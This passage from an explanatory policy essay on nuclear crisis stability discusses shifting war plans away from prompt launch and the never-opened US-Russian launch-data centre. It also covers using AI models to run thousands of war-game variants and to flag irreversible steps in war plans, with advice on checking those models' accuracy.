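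Brown and Lewis would change the war plans rather than the alert status of the missiles. They want the president to drop the requirement for a prompt response and tell the military to plan and practise for retaliation that comes days later. Some weapons would stay on alert, but they would be meant to survive an attack so that the president had time to confirm what had happened. This needs no treaty or inspection, and it avoids a race to restore alert because no missile has to come off alert. In 2013 the Obama administration asked the Pentagon to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans but kept the option.

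Changing the plans would probably help more in ending a war than storing warheads separately, because A and B would have returned their warheads to their missiles long before the first nuclear strike. A habit of waiting would still be useful on the fifth day of the war, when A's radar shows one missile and the ceasefire is three hours old. Waiting depends on having weapons that can survive an attack, though, which is easier for a country with many submarines than for one with 20 launch units.

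Better shared information would also give leaders more time. In 1998 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on missile launches and discussed a joint centre to handle the exchange. The centre never opened, although later administrations tried to revive the idea.

### Using AI to prepare

AI could make exercises much cheaper. The organisers of Guardian Tiger III played it only once, but a set of AI models could play thousands of versions of such a game, changing one detail at a time, such as how many crews miss the halt order. This would help find rare failures. If a plan fails in one game out of 100, there is an 86 percent chance that the failure would not appear in any of 15 games with human players. In 1,000 games played by models, it would appear about ten times, and officials could then play through that case themselves.

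RAND's automated war game of the 1980s shows how this could go wrong. Its designers meant the rules to be readable. But according to a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, summarised by Air University, the rules grew so complex that government users and military staff could not interpret or control the system, and they abandoned it as a practical tool.

Before relying on AI exercises, a government should run the models on games that people have already played and check whether the models make similar choices and fail at similar points. It should also check that the models will sometimes accept a compromise, since those in Payne's tournament never made a concession. An exercise about ending a war is useless if none of the players will agree to end it. Even a close match with the human players would not show that the models act as leaders would in a real war.

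AI could also search war plans for steps that nobody can undo. Killing the enemy's leader is an obvious example. Others are easier to miss, such as sending a submarine out of contact with orders that no later message can cancel, or bombing the telephone exchange that carries the hotline. A model could flag each one so that planners can consider whether it could be delayed.

A plan may contain many irreversible steps, so even an accurate model could miss one. If A's plan has ten and the model finds each with 90 percent probability, the chance that it finds all ten is only about 35 percent. Adding a check by an equally accurate officer, whose mistakes are independent of the model's, would raise that to about 90 percent. A's staff could measure the model's accuracy by adding irreversible steps to old plans and counting how many it finds. They should use plans from several commands, because a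 model that finds a dangerous order to a bomber may miss one to a submarine.
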